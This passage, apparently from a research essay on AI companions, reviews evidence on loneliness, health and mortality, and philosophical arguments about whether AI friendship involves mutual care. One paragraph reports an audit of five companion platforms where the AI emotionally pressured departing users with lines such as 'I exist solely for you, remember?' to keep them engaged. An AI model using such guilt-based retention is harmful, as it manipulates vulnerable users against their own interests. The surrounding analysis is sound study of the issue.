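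A national survey that asked only about people's main reason for using chatbots would also miss most companion users. Only 11.8% of the 1,131 people named companionship as their main reason, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot.

### Reddit posts before and after Replika

The studies discussed so far all depend on how people answer questions. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead analysed what people wrote on Reddit. These users didn't have to decide whether an AI counts among "people", so the wide and narrow readings of that word don't arise.

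They compared the posts of 1,984 Replika users in the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. For comparison, they used people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither. They matched the groups on posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress, and then calculated a difference in differences:

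effect = (change among Replika users) − (change in the comparison group)

The share of posts expressing loneliness rose by an estimated 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users than in a comparison group, depending on which group was used. The share showing signs of suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points more. Replika users also wrote more about their relationships.

These changes are small in absolute terms, but signs of suicidal thoughts are serious even when rare. Whether the posts show that people became lonelier is harder to judge. Yuan and colleagues identified lonely posts with a program trained to recognize words and phrases typical of a Reddit forum for lonely people. The program might label a post lonely because it recommends Replika to anyone who needs someone to talk to, even if the writer is content. The analysis covers people's whole posting history, so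 after the first Replika post it would include many posts about companionship that the comparison groups had no reason to write.

Timing is also a problem, because someone may have used Replika for months before posting about it, or downloaded it the week after a breakup. Matching people on their average distress over the previous year would not capture a crisis that had just begun. Such crises seem to have been common. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that many of the 18 companion users the researchers interviewed had turned to AI during loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship.

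The interviewees were lonely by the usual standard. Their average answers on the three-item scale add up to 6.7 out of 9, compared with 3.89 among the older Americans whom Hughes and colleagues surveyed. One of them no longer saw the need for a social circle and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." That sounds like a companion closing the loneliness gap by making a person want friends less, though the same interviewee had also tried to put human relationships first and kept ending up alone in bed, chatting with Replika. Another used a fictional character to rehearse a conversation with a friend and found that it helped.

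### Whether AI takes the place of human contact

The surveys can't establish that AI companions reduce human contact, but the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up AI assistants, provides some causal evidence. The two-week group had more daily social interactions than the other group, and the gap grew over the two weeks. Both groups spent about the same time working, so the extra socialising doesn't seem to have replaced work.

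In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated how much of the fall in loneliness was explained by changes in social life after the first week. More time spent socialising accounted for a fall of 0.025 standard deviations, and greater satisfaction with social life for 0.054. The two estimates come from separate models and overlap, so they can't be added together. They suggest that the quality of social contact may have mattered at least as much as the amount.

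The amount of time people usually spent with AI each day made no difference to how much they gained from stopping. If AI simply used up time people would otherwise spend with friends, the heaviest users should have gained the most. AI may instead remove reasons to ask other people for help, as some participants' accounts suggest.

An AI companion could also displace human contact by providing the conversation itself. The trial barely tested this, since its participants used AI mostly for practical tasks. People were already talking less before modern chatbots existed. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings which found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, a total drop of 28%. Some companion users may therefore have taken up AI because they had already lost touch with people.

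### The most strongly bonded users

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, come closest to describing people who are deeply attached to an AI. They reanalysed a survey of 467 adults in Britain and the United States who used AI for social purposes, three quarters of them with general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. They used latent profile analysis to sort people into five groups with similar patterns of answers.

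The grouping used five measures. Two covered the relationship: how enriching the exchanges felt and how much the person felt in step with the AI. The other three were how useful people found the AI, how much they thought it could feel things such as pleasure or fear, and how much they saw it as part of themselves, which they showed by choosing a picture of two overlapping circles. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

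| Group, in plain terms | Share | Sees AI as able to feel | Loneliness | Relatedness need satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly bonded | 6.5% | 3.94 | 2.63 | 6.00 |
| Close but more casual | 35.9% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Neutral | 22.2% | 3.43 | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Fairly detached | 27.2% | 1.69 | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Least engaged | 8.3% | 1.13 | 4.05 | 2.67 |

The stronger users' bond with their AI companion, the higher their relatedness need satisfaction, the sense of being close to and cared for by others. Loneliness did not follow the same pattern, since fairly detached users were about as lonely as close but casual ones. The strongly bonded group was significantly less lonely than the neutral and least engaged groups, but not significantly less lonely than the other two.

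Group membership explained 34% of the variance in relatedness and only 4% in loneliness. The difference of 1.42 points in loneliness between the top and bottom rows may seem too large for 4%, but those two groups are small. To find the variance between groups, one squares each group's distance from the overall average (3.52 for loneliness), multiplies it by the group's share, and adds up the results:

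- **Loneliness:** 0.065 × (2.63 − 3.52)² gives 0.05 for the strongly bonded group. All five groups together give 0.12.
- **Relatedness:** the same calculation, with an overall average of 4.20, gives 1.06.

The published percentages imply that the total variance was about 3 for both measures. Differences between the groups therefore account for about 4% of the variation in loneliness (0.12 ÷ 3) and roughly a third of the variation in relatedness.

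The high figure for relatedness is weaker evidence than it appears. Sahandi and Banks used questions that the original survey had adapted to cover how interacting with the AI influenced people's feelings of closeness and care, such as "how close and connected you feel with others". The researchers had already grouped people partly by how bonded they felt with the AI, so it is not surprising that those who felt most bonded also credited it with making them feel close to others. The loneliness questions are the better test of whether bonded people feel less lonely in their lives overall, because they covered the past two weeks in general and did not mention AI.

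On that test, the strongly bonded group did well, but it contained only about 30 people, and the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the least engaged group was roughly 0.5 to 2.4 points. Everyone answered only once, so it is unclear whether the bond relieved loneliness or whether people who were not lonely to begin with found it easier to enjoy an AI's company. Unhappy users may also have quit before the survey. The analysis included no measure of human ties, so some of the 30 could also have had close human relationships.

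Even the strongly bonded users did not, on average, credit the AI with feelings. They scored 3.94, just below the midpoint of 4. This average could hide disagreement, with half the group convinced that the AI felt things and half convinced that it didn't. But it suggests that people can bond closely with an AI without firmly believing that it feels anything. Real users might therefore hesitate, like the contented man, over the statement "cares about my feelings" in the support questionnaire by Zimet and colleagues.

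### From individual users to a whole population

Taken at face value, these results could lead to very different predictions about a country of people bonded to AI. If everyone resembled Sahandi and Banks's strongly bonded group, average loneliness would be 2.63, well below the 3.52 among all the users they studied. If everyone instead became one standard deviation more engaged, and the link in Zhang and colleagues' follow-up were causal, people would spend 0.17 standard deviations less time together, and that loss of contact would lower well-being by about 0.02. A fall that small would be hard to detect in a national survey.

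Neither prediction is reliable, and the evidence is weakest for people strongly bonded to AI companions, who matter most to this question. Only about 12 of the 331 people still using chatbots in the Character.AI follow-up described a chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner. No study here followed a sizeable group of strongly bonded people over time while also measuring their ties to other people.

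Social contact may also fall more across a whole population than among individual users, because a meeting takes two people. Suppose two friends used to meet every week, and each now feels like going out 80% of the time. If their moods are independent, they will meet in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of weeks. Their contact falls by 36%, although each has withdrawn by only 20%. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern, that people who turn to AI companions also reduce the company available to those around them. A survey that compares heavy users with light users misses part of this loss, because the light users are seeing less of their friends too.

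Other harms might shrink if most people had an AI companion, because users would have less reason to hide it and might feel less cut off from others. Some of the people Yuan and colleagues interviewed met with disapproval when they talked about their AI companions, and one said that family and friends complained about the time spent on the companions.

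## Whether a good score would still predict health and practical help

Governments care about social connection largely because people with weak ties tend to have worse health and die sooner. The evidence comes from studies that followed people whose friends, partners and confidants were human. A low loneliness score predicted better health for those people, but it may be a weaker predictor for someone whose closest tie is to an AI companion, depending on which part of a human relationship protected their health.

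### Which measures predict death

*Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) combined 148 studies that followed 308,849 people for an average of 7.5 years. People with stronger relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving (odds ratio 1.50, 95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.59).

Odds are the number who survive divided by the number who die, so this does not mean that 50% more people survived. On average, 29% of participants died during a study. If 33 in 100 people with weak ties died, the steps are:

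1. 67 ÷ 33 = 2.03, the odds of surviving with weak ties.
2. 2.03 × 1.5 = 3.05, the odds with strong ties.
3. 3.05 ÷ (1 + 3.05) = 75%.

Survival therefore rises from 67% to 75%, which is still a large difference. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues compare it with the effect of well-known risks such as smoking. The odds ratio varied with what the researchers had measured:

| Measure | Studies | Odds ratio for survival | 95% confidence interval |
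|---|---|---|---|
| Several aspects of social integration together | 30 | 1.91 | 1.63 to 2.23 |
| Social network | 71 | 1.45 | 1.32 to 1.59 |
| Not being lonely | 8 | 1.45 | 1.08 to 1.94 |
| Not being isolated | 8 | 1.40 | 1.06 to 1.86 |
| Believing that support is available | 73 | 1.35 | 1.22 to 1.49 |
| Receiving support | 9 | 1.22 | 0.91 to 1.63 |
| Not living alone | 17 | 1.19 | 0.99 to 1.44 |

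The best predictor of survival combines factors such as marriage, network size and taking part in social life. An AI companion hardly changes these. The result for loneliness comes from only eight studies. Support that people actually received did not clearly predict survival, perhaps because those who get the most help are often already ill.

Holt-Lunstad and colleagues also left out studies in which the support came from a "nonhuman" source, such as a pet or a higher power. Their results therefore can't show whether support from an AI would protect anyone.

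In *Loneliness and social isolation as risk factors for mortality* (2015), Holt-Lunstad and other colleagues later adjusted for other differences between people and found that the odds of dying were 29% higher for isolated people, 26% higher for lonely people and 32% higher for people living alone. They found no difference between objective and subjective measures in predicting death.

Newer reviews find that isolation predicts death more strongly than loneliness does. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* (Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 studies of older adults and found a hazard ratio of 1.14 for loneliness, meaning that lonely people's risk of dying at any given time was 14% higher. The matching figure for isolation, quoted in *The unequal cognitive consequences of social disconnection*, is 1.35. *Loneliness without an epidemic* cites another review, of 90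 studies and 2.2 million people, that found similar ratios of 1.14 for loneliness and 1.32 for isolation.

If the newer reviews are right, an AI companion mainly reduces loneliness, the weaker predictor. The contented man with no human friends or relatives would avoid the 14% higher risk linked to loneliness but still face the larger risk linked to isolation. Even the 14% is uncertain, because Nakou and colleagues found signs that studies with unwelcome results had gone unpublished, and they estimate that a new study could plausibly find a hazard ratio from 0.89 to 1.46.

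### How much of the link is cause and effect

WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year. WHO's plain-language summary uses causal wording, describing loneliness as "leading to" these deaths, which it dates to 2014–2019.

Estimates of this kind usually depend on an attributable fraction, the share of deaths that would not have happened if nobody had been lonely:

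fraction = p(R − 1) ÷ (1 + p(R − 1))

WHO estimates that one in six people is lonely. If lonely people are 1.26 times as likely to die as others, as in the 2015 review, loneliness accounts for 4.2% of deaths. If they are 1.14 times as likely, it accounts for 2.3%, so the choice of review nearly halves the total.

The formula also assumes that loneliness causes the extra deaths. If half of all lonely people took up AI companions and stopped reporting loneliness, p would halve and the estimated deaths would fall by about half, whether or not fewer people died.

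Some of the link probably runs the other way, from illness to loneliness. *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States* compared adults who had a recorded diagnosis of loneliness with similar adults who didn't. Survival was 1.6 percentage points lower in the lonely group after one year and 2.8 points lower after five. More than half of the five-year gap had opened within the first year, which seems fast for loneliness to kill people but would make sense if some of the lonely group were already seriously ill when they were diagnosed.

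Researchers can't randomly assign people to long-term loneliness, so *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health* (Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of three imperfect methods, mostly using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The methods are adjusting for known differences between people, comparing siblings, and using genetic variants that make loneliness slightly more likely. People inherit their genes before any illness begins, so illness can't have caused the genetic differences.

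Loneliness appeared to worsen depression, lower life satisfaction and make people more likely to have several illnesses at once. Lonely people were also more likely to die, even in comparisons between siblings, but the genetic estimate was too imprecise to confirm that loneliness was the cause. Hilliard and colleagues found no consistent evidence that loneliness or isolation caused heart disease, stroke or diabetes, but could not rule it out. In less cautious news coverage, *Loneliness, Social Isolation Linked to 871,000 Annual Deaths, WHO Finds* (Anderson, 2025) reports that loneliness and isolation increase the risk of stroke by 32% and heart disease by 29%.

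In one of the genetic analyses, isolation seemed to make people less happy, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for loneliness. If isolation makes people unhappy mainly by making them lonely, an AI companion that relieves loneliness could protect their mood even if they stay isolated.

### What other people do for a person's health

Researchers have proposed several ways in which relationships could keep people healthy, but *Social Integration, Social Support, and All-Cause, Cardiovascular Disease and Cause-Specific Mortality* notes that they remain poorly understood. An AI companion can already do part of what other people do:

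| Route to better health | AI companion now | Perhaps later | Needs a body or a place in a community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe and less stressed | Comfort at any hour | Calming the user when sensors detect stress | Touch |
| Healthy habits | Reminders and encouragement | Advice based on sleep or activity data | Shared meals and walks |
| Noticing illness | Questions about symptoms the user mentions | Detecting a fall and calling an ambulance | Seeing that someone looks unwell |
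| Physical care | Instructions | Some care through a robot | Washing, lifting and driving |
| Money and shelter | Help with forms | Applying for aid on the user's behalf | A loan or a spare room |
| Introductions | Suggesting a club | Matching users with one another | Bringing someone into a circle of friends |

The strongest case for a health benefit from AI companions is that they could reduce stress. Support from other people lowers the stress hormone cortisol, according to George Mason University (2025), and believing that support is available may matter more than using it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* points out that chatbots are available 24 hours a day and that users don't have to return the favour. But most people in the mortality studies who believed they had someone to rely on were presumably right, and could get practical help, such as a lift to hospital,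 as well as comfort.

Chatbots reduce the stress people report. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled six studies of adolescents and young adults and found a reduction of 0.41 standard deviations. It is less clear whether chatbots also calm the body. *Physiological Responses to Virtual Reality‐Based Stress Regulation and Relaxation Interventions* describes an experiment in which 56 students got support from a real person, a virtual character or nobody. After a stressful task, heart rates were lower with the real person than with a computer-controlled character or no support. The groups were tiny and the character gave scripted answers, so a modern companion might do better.

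*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Researchers would record people's heart rate or similar signals while they were with their own artificial agent, with a comparable one, and alone. If only their own agent calmed them, the bond itself would seem to matter.

Holt-Lunstad and colleagues suggest that friends and relatives encourage healthy behaviour, set an example, and give a person roles that bring self-esteem and purpose. An AI can remind the contented man to take his tablets, perhaps more patiently than a wife would. But it can't set an example by giving up smoking with him, and he has no grandchild to stay healthy for.

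An AI companion that talks with a man every day might be the first to notice that he has become confused. But if he has a stroke and stops replying, the companion can get help only if it has permission and a way to call for it. Otherwise it may wait for his next message, whereas a friend who expected him for lunch would ring and then come round.

**Physical care, money and shelter** depend least on conversation. The woman who sees her brother only twice a year may be much safer than the contented man, because her brother could look after her for a week or lend her the rent. If the man loses his job, he could even lose his companion because he can't pay the subscription. Public services can replace some of this help, so a lack of human ties might do less harm in a country with good home care and generous benefits.

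**Introductions.** An AI can suggest that he meet new people, but it can't invite him to dinner with them as a friend could. He may also be less able to follow that advice when he needs it most. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* argues that students with little real-life support may lack what they need to act on a chatbot's suggestions.

### Pets and media figures

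People also form ties with animals, and with performers or fictional characters who can't know them. Pets offer some evidence that a tie needn't be with another human to affect the body. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* cites evidence that company can reduce the stress response across species as well as between humans.

*Evidence of Physiological Co-Modulation During Human-Animal Interaction* (2025) reviewed studies of whether people's and animals' bodies change together. Of three studies that measured both heart rate and cortisol, one with dogs found no link, one with horses found a link, and another with horses found a partial link. Even a clear link would not show that animals help people live longer, and it would be hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no heartbeat or hormones.

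A dog is a weak comparison for practical reasons too. It needs walking, which gives its owner exercise and a chance to meet the neighbours, so the bond might explain little of dog owners' good health.

A parasocial relationship, meaning an attachment to someone like a television presenter or a character in a novel, is closer to AI companionship in that the other party isn't physically present. But an AI can tell a user with chest pains to call an ambulance, which a presenter or character can't do. Research on parasocial relationships has mostly concerned comfort and belonging, and there seems to be no good evidence on whether they affect how long people live. We therefore can't determine an AI companion's effect on health from either comparison.

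### The missing long-term studies

No published study appears to link AI companionship to physical health over several years. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* covered only 12 months, the Reddit research that HIIT describes covered only two years, and neither was about physical health.

Evidence like that for human ties will take time. Anyone who took up a chatbot when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 will not reach 7.5 years of use, the average follow-up in the 148 studies, until 2030. A study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in death rates between equal numbers of users and non-users, it needs roughly this many deaths:

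deaths needed = 31.4 ÷ (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a ratio of 1.14, the study would need 31.4 ÷ 0.131² ≈ 1,830 deaths. If 29% of participants died, as in the earlier studies, it would need about 6,300 people. A study of young adults, of whom perhaps 1% would die over the same period, would need more than 180,000. Researchers could get results sooner by measuring blood pressure, sleep or hospital admissions.

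### When a loneliness score becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in the 1970s. This can happen without cheating, because people look for the easiest way to improve the number, and that way may leave out whatever made the number informative.

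Suppose a town has 1,000 people. Each has a 10% risk of dying in the next ten years, plus 1 percentage point if they are lonely and 3 points if they have nobody to help them. There are 200 lonely people, of whom 100 have nobody to help. Among the other 800, 80 have nobody. The average risks are:

- **Lonely people:** 10 + 1 + (0.5 × 3) = 12.5%.
- **Everyone else:** 10 + (0.1 × 3) = 10.3%.

Suppose a planner has £10,000 to spend on 100 lonely people who have nobody to help them. An AI companion costs £100 per person, and a programme of shared meals and home visits costs £250 per person. Assume, generously, that both end loneliness for everyone they reach. Only the programme of meals and visits also gives people someone who will help them.

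| | AI companions | Community programme |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100 | 40 |
| Lonely people remaining | 100 | 160 |
| People who gain someone to help them | 0 | 40 |
| Deaths prevented, estimated from loneliness scores | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Deaths actually prevented | 1.0 | 1.6 |

If her superiors judge her on loneliness scores alone, the planner will choose the companions. Her estimate of lives saved will support the choice, because she counts the full 2.2-point gap between lonely people and everyone else as a benefit for each person who stops being lonely. But a companion removes only the 1 point that comes from loneliness, while the programme removes all 4.

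If the programme cost more than £400 a person, it would reach fewer than 25 people, and the companions would prevent more deaths. But the companions would do better on the loneliness score whenever they were cheaper than the programme, even by £1.

Once the planner has bought the companions, the score also becomes a worse guide to who is at risk of dying. The 100 people who are still lonely all have someone to help them, so their risk is 11%. The other 900 now include 180 who have nobody to help them, and their average risk is 10.6%. Lonely people are now only 4% more likely to die than everyone else, down from 21%. If the companions also displaced some contact with other people, more people would have nobody to help them, and the score would still look good.

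Real planning models contain a similar step. *Comparative effectiveness of nature-based social prescribing to alleviate loneliness in Spain* (Papon, Jahn and colleagues, 2026) modelled the lifetime effects of a Barcelona programme of nine weekly group activities in nature. If a person's De Jong Gierveld loneliness score fell by two points or more, the model gave them the same risk of disease and death as someone who wasn't lonely.

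That is a reasonable simplification for a programme that brings people together, though Papon and colleagues acknowledge that they found no direct evidence for it. It would be much riskier for a chatbot. The contented man scores 5 on this scale if he takes "people" to mean only humans and 2 if he includes his companion, so he could count as a success, with a longer predicted life, just by changing how he reads the questions.

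### The worth of feeling less lonely

The planner could understand all this and still choose the companions, because 100 people would stop feeling lonely instead of 40. Similarly, a painkiller is worth taking for arthritis even if it doesn't treat the disease or help the person live longer.

Papon and colleagues' results suggest that much of a programme's benefit can be relief from loneliness rather than longer life. In their model, the nature programme added an average of 0.30 years of life, but 2.62 years with reduced loneliness. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Reporting the two separately still lets a planner value relief from loneliness without treating it as a sign of better health.

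Relief from loneliness might also protect mental health, since Hilliard and colleagues found evidence that loneliness contributes to depression. But the relief would have to last, and there was little sign of that in the trials. The chatbot in the UBC trial did appear to ease negative mood.

The main reason for caution is that loneliness may be useful in prompting people to seek company. Vivek Murthy, the former US Surgeon General who co-chaired WHO's commission, has compared it to hunger or thirst, as Anderson quotes. A pill that stopped hunger without providing food would be dangerous, and an AI companion that relieved loneliness could similarly keep a man of 25 from making the friends he will need at 60. But a housebound woman of 90 who has outlived her friends can do little about her loneliness, so an evening without it benefits her even if it doesn't help her live longer.

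## The objection that an AI companion gives and receives no care

Suppose an AI companion ended the contented man's loneliness for good, and public services met his practical needs so well that his health never suffered. Many philosophers would say that his social life still lacked something important. Their argument makes no prediction about his mood or his lifespan:

1. A flourishing social life includes relationships of mutual care.
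2. A relationship with an AI companion is not one of mutual care.
3. So people whose only ties are to AI companions lack part of a flourishing social life, however well they score.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it covers only people with no other ties. The woman who sees her brother twice a year may have mutual care with him. For the argument to apply to her, it would need a stronger premise, such as that a person's *closest* relationship should be mutual. That premise is harder to defend because it would also count against a woman devoted to a husband with severe dementia. In the invented country of 1,000 people, the argument applies most clearly to the 500 who have no human to turn to.

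### Aristotle on goodwill

The first premise goes back to Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle argues that friendship requires mutual and recognised goodwill. Goodwill means wishing another person well for that person's own sake. A man can love wine, but it would be ridiculous for him to wish the wine well. At most he hopes it will keep so that he can drink it. Goodwill towards a person becomes friendship only when that person returns it and each knows how the other feels.

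Aristotle thought the best friendships were based on good character, but he described even the lesser ones, based on usefulness or pleasure, as mutual. On his account, a useful and pleasant AI companion would not count as a lesser friend unless it also wished its user well.

He also claimed that nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good. That seems too strong, since some hermits appear to have done so. A more modest claim is common today. Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, note that philosophers who think well-being consists of a list of goods often include friendship as valuable in itself. Someone who thinks well-being is only a matter of how life feels would reject that premise.

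### Three ways care can be missing

The complaint that a relationship with an AI is one-sided could mean that the AI doesn't care about the user, that the user can't do the AI any good for its own sake, or that nobody needs the user. Critics often run these together, but other relationships show that one can be true without the others:

| Who the person is close to | Does the other party care about the person? | Can the person benefit it for its own sake? | Does it need the person? |
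|---|---|---|---|
| A self-sufficient old friend | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| A newborn baby | Not yet | Yes | Yes |
| A flatterer who is after money | No | Yes | Only for the money |
| An AI companion, according to its critics | No | No | No |

Being needed differs from the other two because it depends on a person's whole life. A woman could confide only in an AI and still be the one her brother rings when his car won't start. But if nobody relies on her in this way, she lacks something Aristotle valued highly. He asked what use prosperity is without the chance to do good to others, especially friends. *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) quotes a professor of gerontology who doubts that AI would address loneliness, partly because social ties give older people a chance to contribute as well as receive.

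### Why critics think care fails in both directions

In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, the philosopher Grace Helton (2026) argues that neither an AI companion nor its user can act as a friend to the other. Helton proposes a "caring constraint", which requires that friends care about each other for the other's sake and that this care dispose each of them to look after the other, also for the other's sake.

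Helton accepts that a chatbot can provide care, in the sense that its words comfort people. But she thinks it has no consciousness, emotions or deep values, so it can't care about them.

A user who looked after a chatbot for its own sake would be furthering interests that it has in its own right, and according to the objection it has none. Helton thinks that any interests a language model has come from its function or from what people want of it, much as a car has an "interest" in regular repairs. A careful owner looks after the car, but not for the car's sake. Likewise, a user who wants to make her companion happy, however sincerely, would not be looking after it for its own sake.

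One could object that caring depends only on the carer's state of mind. A mother who sends parcels to her son in the army, not knowing that he has died, is still a caring mother. Helton answers that friendship is valuable partly because it is mutual, so it needs someone who can receive care as well as someone who wants to give it. That seems right about friendship, but the mother is still a caring person, and a devoted user can be one too, even if her care does nobody any good.

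A reader of Helton's post asked what justifies the assumption that language models have no interests, and suggested that having desires, which can be satisfied or frustrated, might be enough to give them interests. Helton replied that desires probably require experiences that no language model has. She compared language models to the human visual system, which learns and makes predictions in very complex ways although nobody thinks it has desires. The comparison shows that complex learning isn't enough for desire, but not that language models lack whatever else desire requires, so her argument still depends on a disputed view about which things have experiences.

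Lott and Hasselberger reach the same conclusion but rely less on consciousness. They agree that a chatbot doesn't love its user, but they mainly argue that the user can't sensibly be a friend *to* the chatbot, because it has no good of its own. They liken the chatbot to a car and contrast it with a camel. Both cars and camels have parts with functions, and sand in the fuel line is bad for a car just as cyanide is bad for a camel. But nobody can explain what a car as a whole is for without mentioning human purposes, whereas a camel's heart and lungs serve the camel's own life.

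One reply is that people befriend the character they talk to, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made Lamentbot cheerful, the character would be better off but the product would be broken. The chatbot's good could therefore mean the character's good or the product's. They argue that neither gives the user anything to care about for its own sake, because the designers made both the character and the software to serve human purposes.

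A designer's purpose probably can't settle this. People breed dogs to be gentle companions, and Lott and Hasselberger still think a dog has a good of its own, because it is a living thing. Their test depends on how the thing itself works, whatever its maker wanted. It could therefore give different results from Helton's. A houseplant has a good of its own on Lott and Hasselberger's account, although it presumably feels nothing. An AI that could suffer would seem to have the kind of interests Helton requires, even if it were still a commercial product.

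### Whether caring behaviour is enough

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, Danaher (2019) defends the opposite view, that robots can be friends even by Aristotle's highest standard. He starts from the point that nobody can look inside a friend's mind to check that the affection is real. In an earlier essay published by the technology think tank IEET, he wrote that performance is all we ever have to go on. He thinks that if a robot performed as well as a human friend, we would have no grounds to demand more of it.

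Two essays from a 2025 student competition at Oxford challenge different parts of this argument. Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, accepts that behaviour is evidence of friendship but denies that friendship consists of it. In her example, Ala acts in every way like a good friend to Pia, but only because Pia's status improves his own. Most of us would say that Pia is missing something, even if she never learns his motive.

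Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, argues that we have evidence besides behaviour about whether an AI companion cares. Someone watching a play doesn't believe the actors are in love, however well they perform, because she knows they are acting. We also know roughly how language models work. They learn statistical patterns in text and use them to predict what comes next. Prvulovich thinks this process is very unlikely to produce affection.

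Klingsheim's point seems decisive against the view that care is nothing more than caring behaviour. Prvulovich's is less decisive, because a description of brain cells exchanging chemicals doesn't sound like something that would produce affection either. Still, each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can produce it. We have no such first-hand knowledge about an AI, and a system trained on human writing would probably use affectionate language whether or not it felt anything. Its behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of care than the same behaviour from a person, though it is still some evidence.

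Others who share Danaher's conclusion point out that human friends also perform, as when they feign interest in dull stories or tell white lies about haircuts. This argument draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday encounters to acting on a stage. Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, replies that Goffman's actors also go backstage, where they stop performing. For example, a gay man who passes as straight at work usually stops hiding his sexuality from people he wants as friends, and tells them true things about his life. Coggins concludes that friendship requires this kind of disclosure, which a machine without experiences can't make.

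Weijers and Munn avoid the question of what an AI feels by arguing that friendship doesn't require feelings. They think it takes only positive intentions on both sides and interactions that are mostly rewarding. In one of their examples, Shelly is overjoyed when her friend Charlie succeeds and Sam, who is less emotional, is only mildly pleased, but Sam is no worse a friend because both wish Charlie equally well. Prvulovich objects that a nurse can have good intentions towards a patient, and enjoy the patient's company, without being a friend. The example also doesn't settle whether a chatbot can be a friend, because Sam does want Charlie to succeed, and the two sides disagree about whether a chatbot wants anything.

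If Danaher is right, his argument answers the complaint that the AI doesn't care. It might also show that a user can benefit the AI, provided that the AI behaves like something whose life can go better or worse. But the AI's behaviour suggests that it doesn't need the user. A companion may write that it missed a man who has been away for a month, but he will presumably find it no worse for his absence, whereas a baby left without care for that long would have died.

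Danaher's second defence is that friendships of usefulness or pleasure can be one-way and still have value. Ng (2025), in *The Asymmetrical Friend*, would call such a relationship a personalised service. Whatever we call it, this defence gives a good reason to think that an AI companion adds something to a person's life, but what it adds isn't mutual care, so the original argument stands.

### One-sided love and looking after an AI

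Defenders of AI companions can find some support in Aristotle, who also claims in Book 8 that friendship lies more in loving than in being loved. His example is mothers who give their children to others to raise. They go on loving the children without asking for love in return, and are satisfied if they see them prosper.

Lott and Hasselberger discuss two modern writers who make similar points about machines. The roboticist Kate Darling compares ties to robots with ties to pets and notes that we can care for things that don't care back. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker proposes a category of "e-friendship" based on one-way affection. Lott and Hasselberger agree that one-way care can be good, but only where there is something to care for. Aristotle's mothers have a reason to be satisfied because their children really are doing well, and a dog owner can see that her dog is thriving. These cases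 show that a relationship can be worth having even if the love isn't returned, but they don't show this for a companion that has no good of its own.

Yet people do seem to look after their companions. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas argues that these apps appeal to people's wish to give care as well as their wish for comfort. He reports that Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they rated, and that only the loss of a pet ranked higher. That could reflect either wish, since people also mourn those who looked after them.

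An audit of five companion platforms provides more direct evidence. On all five, the AI sometimes put emotional pressure on users who tried to leave, for example by writing "I exist solely for you, remember?" In a sample of the general population, such messages kept people engaged longer. De Freitas thinks they work partly by making the AI seem distressed, so leaving feels like abandoning someone in need. People could also have stayed out of curiosity or annoyance. He predicts that feeling responsible for an AI will help explain why some users see less of other people.

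Complaints about a change to Replika in 2023 suggest that users may be attached to a companion more often than they worry about its welfare. When the company removed erotic roleplay, users wrote of losing a best friend. Lott and Hasselberger judge that most missed what the companion had given them, though a few suggested that the companion itself was suffering. Forum posts are weak evidence, since people who worried about their companions may have been too embarrassed to write about it.

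A widow of 80 might say goodnight to her AI companion every evening so that it won't feel abandoned. This lets her be tender towards something, and she may feel needed for the first time since her husband died. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially drawn in for this reason. Even if her care benefits nobody else, the feeling is surely worth something to her. But it doesn't make her needed, and if she would otherwise have spent the evening with a lonely neighbour, the neighbour misses her company.

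Danaher's earlier essay is more hopeful, suggesting that treating robots as if they were human might train people to be more considerate towards one another. Lott and Hasselberger expect little moral growth, because a companion that exists for its user's benefit never requires patience, forgiveness or sacrifice. Neither side offers evidence about how users later treat other people. Which side is right may depend on the product, since a companion that sulks when its user leaves makes more demands than one that is always cheerful.

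### If future systems have interests of their own

Danaher also suggests that robots might one day be conscious. Lott and Hasselberger limit their argument to existing systems, and Helton writes of language models "in their current form". All three complaints could disappear if a future companion could do well or badly in its own right and came to care about its user. The user could then benefit it for its own sake, and it would need her if it suffered when left alone.

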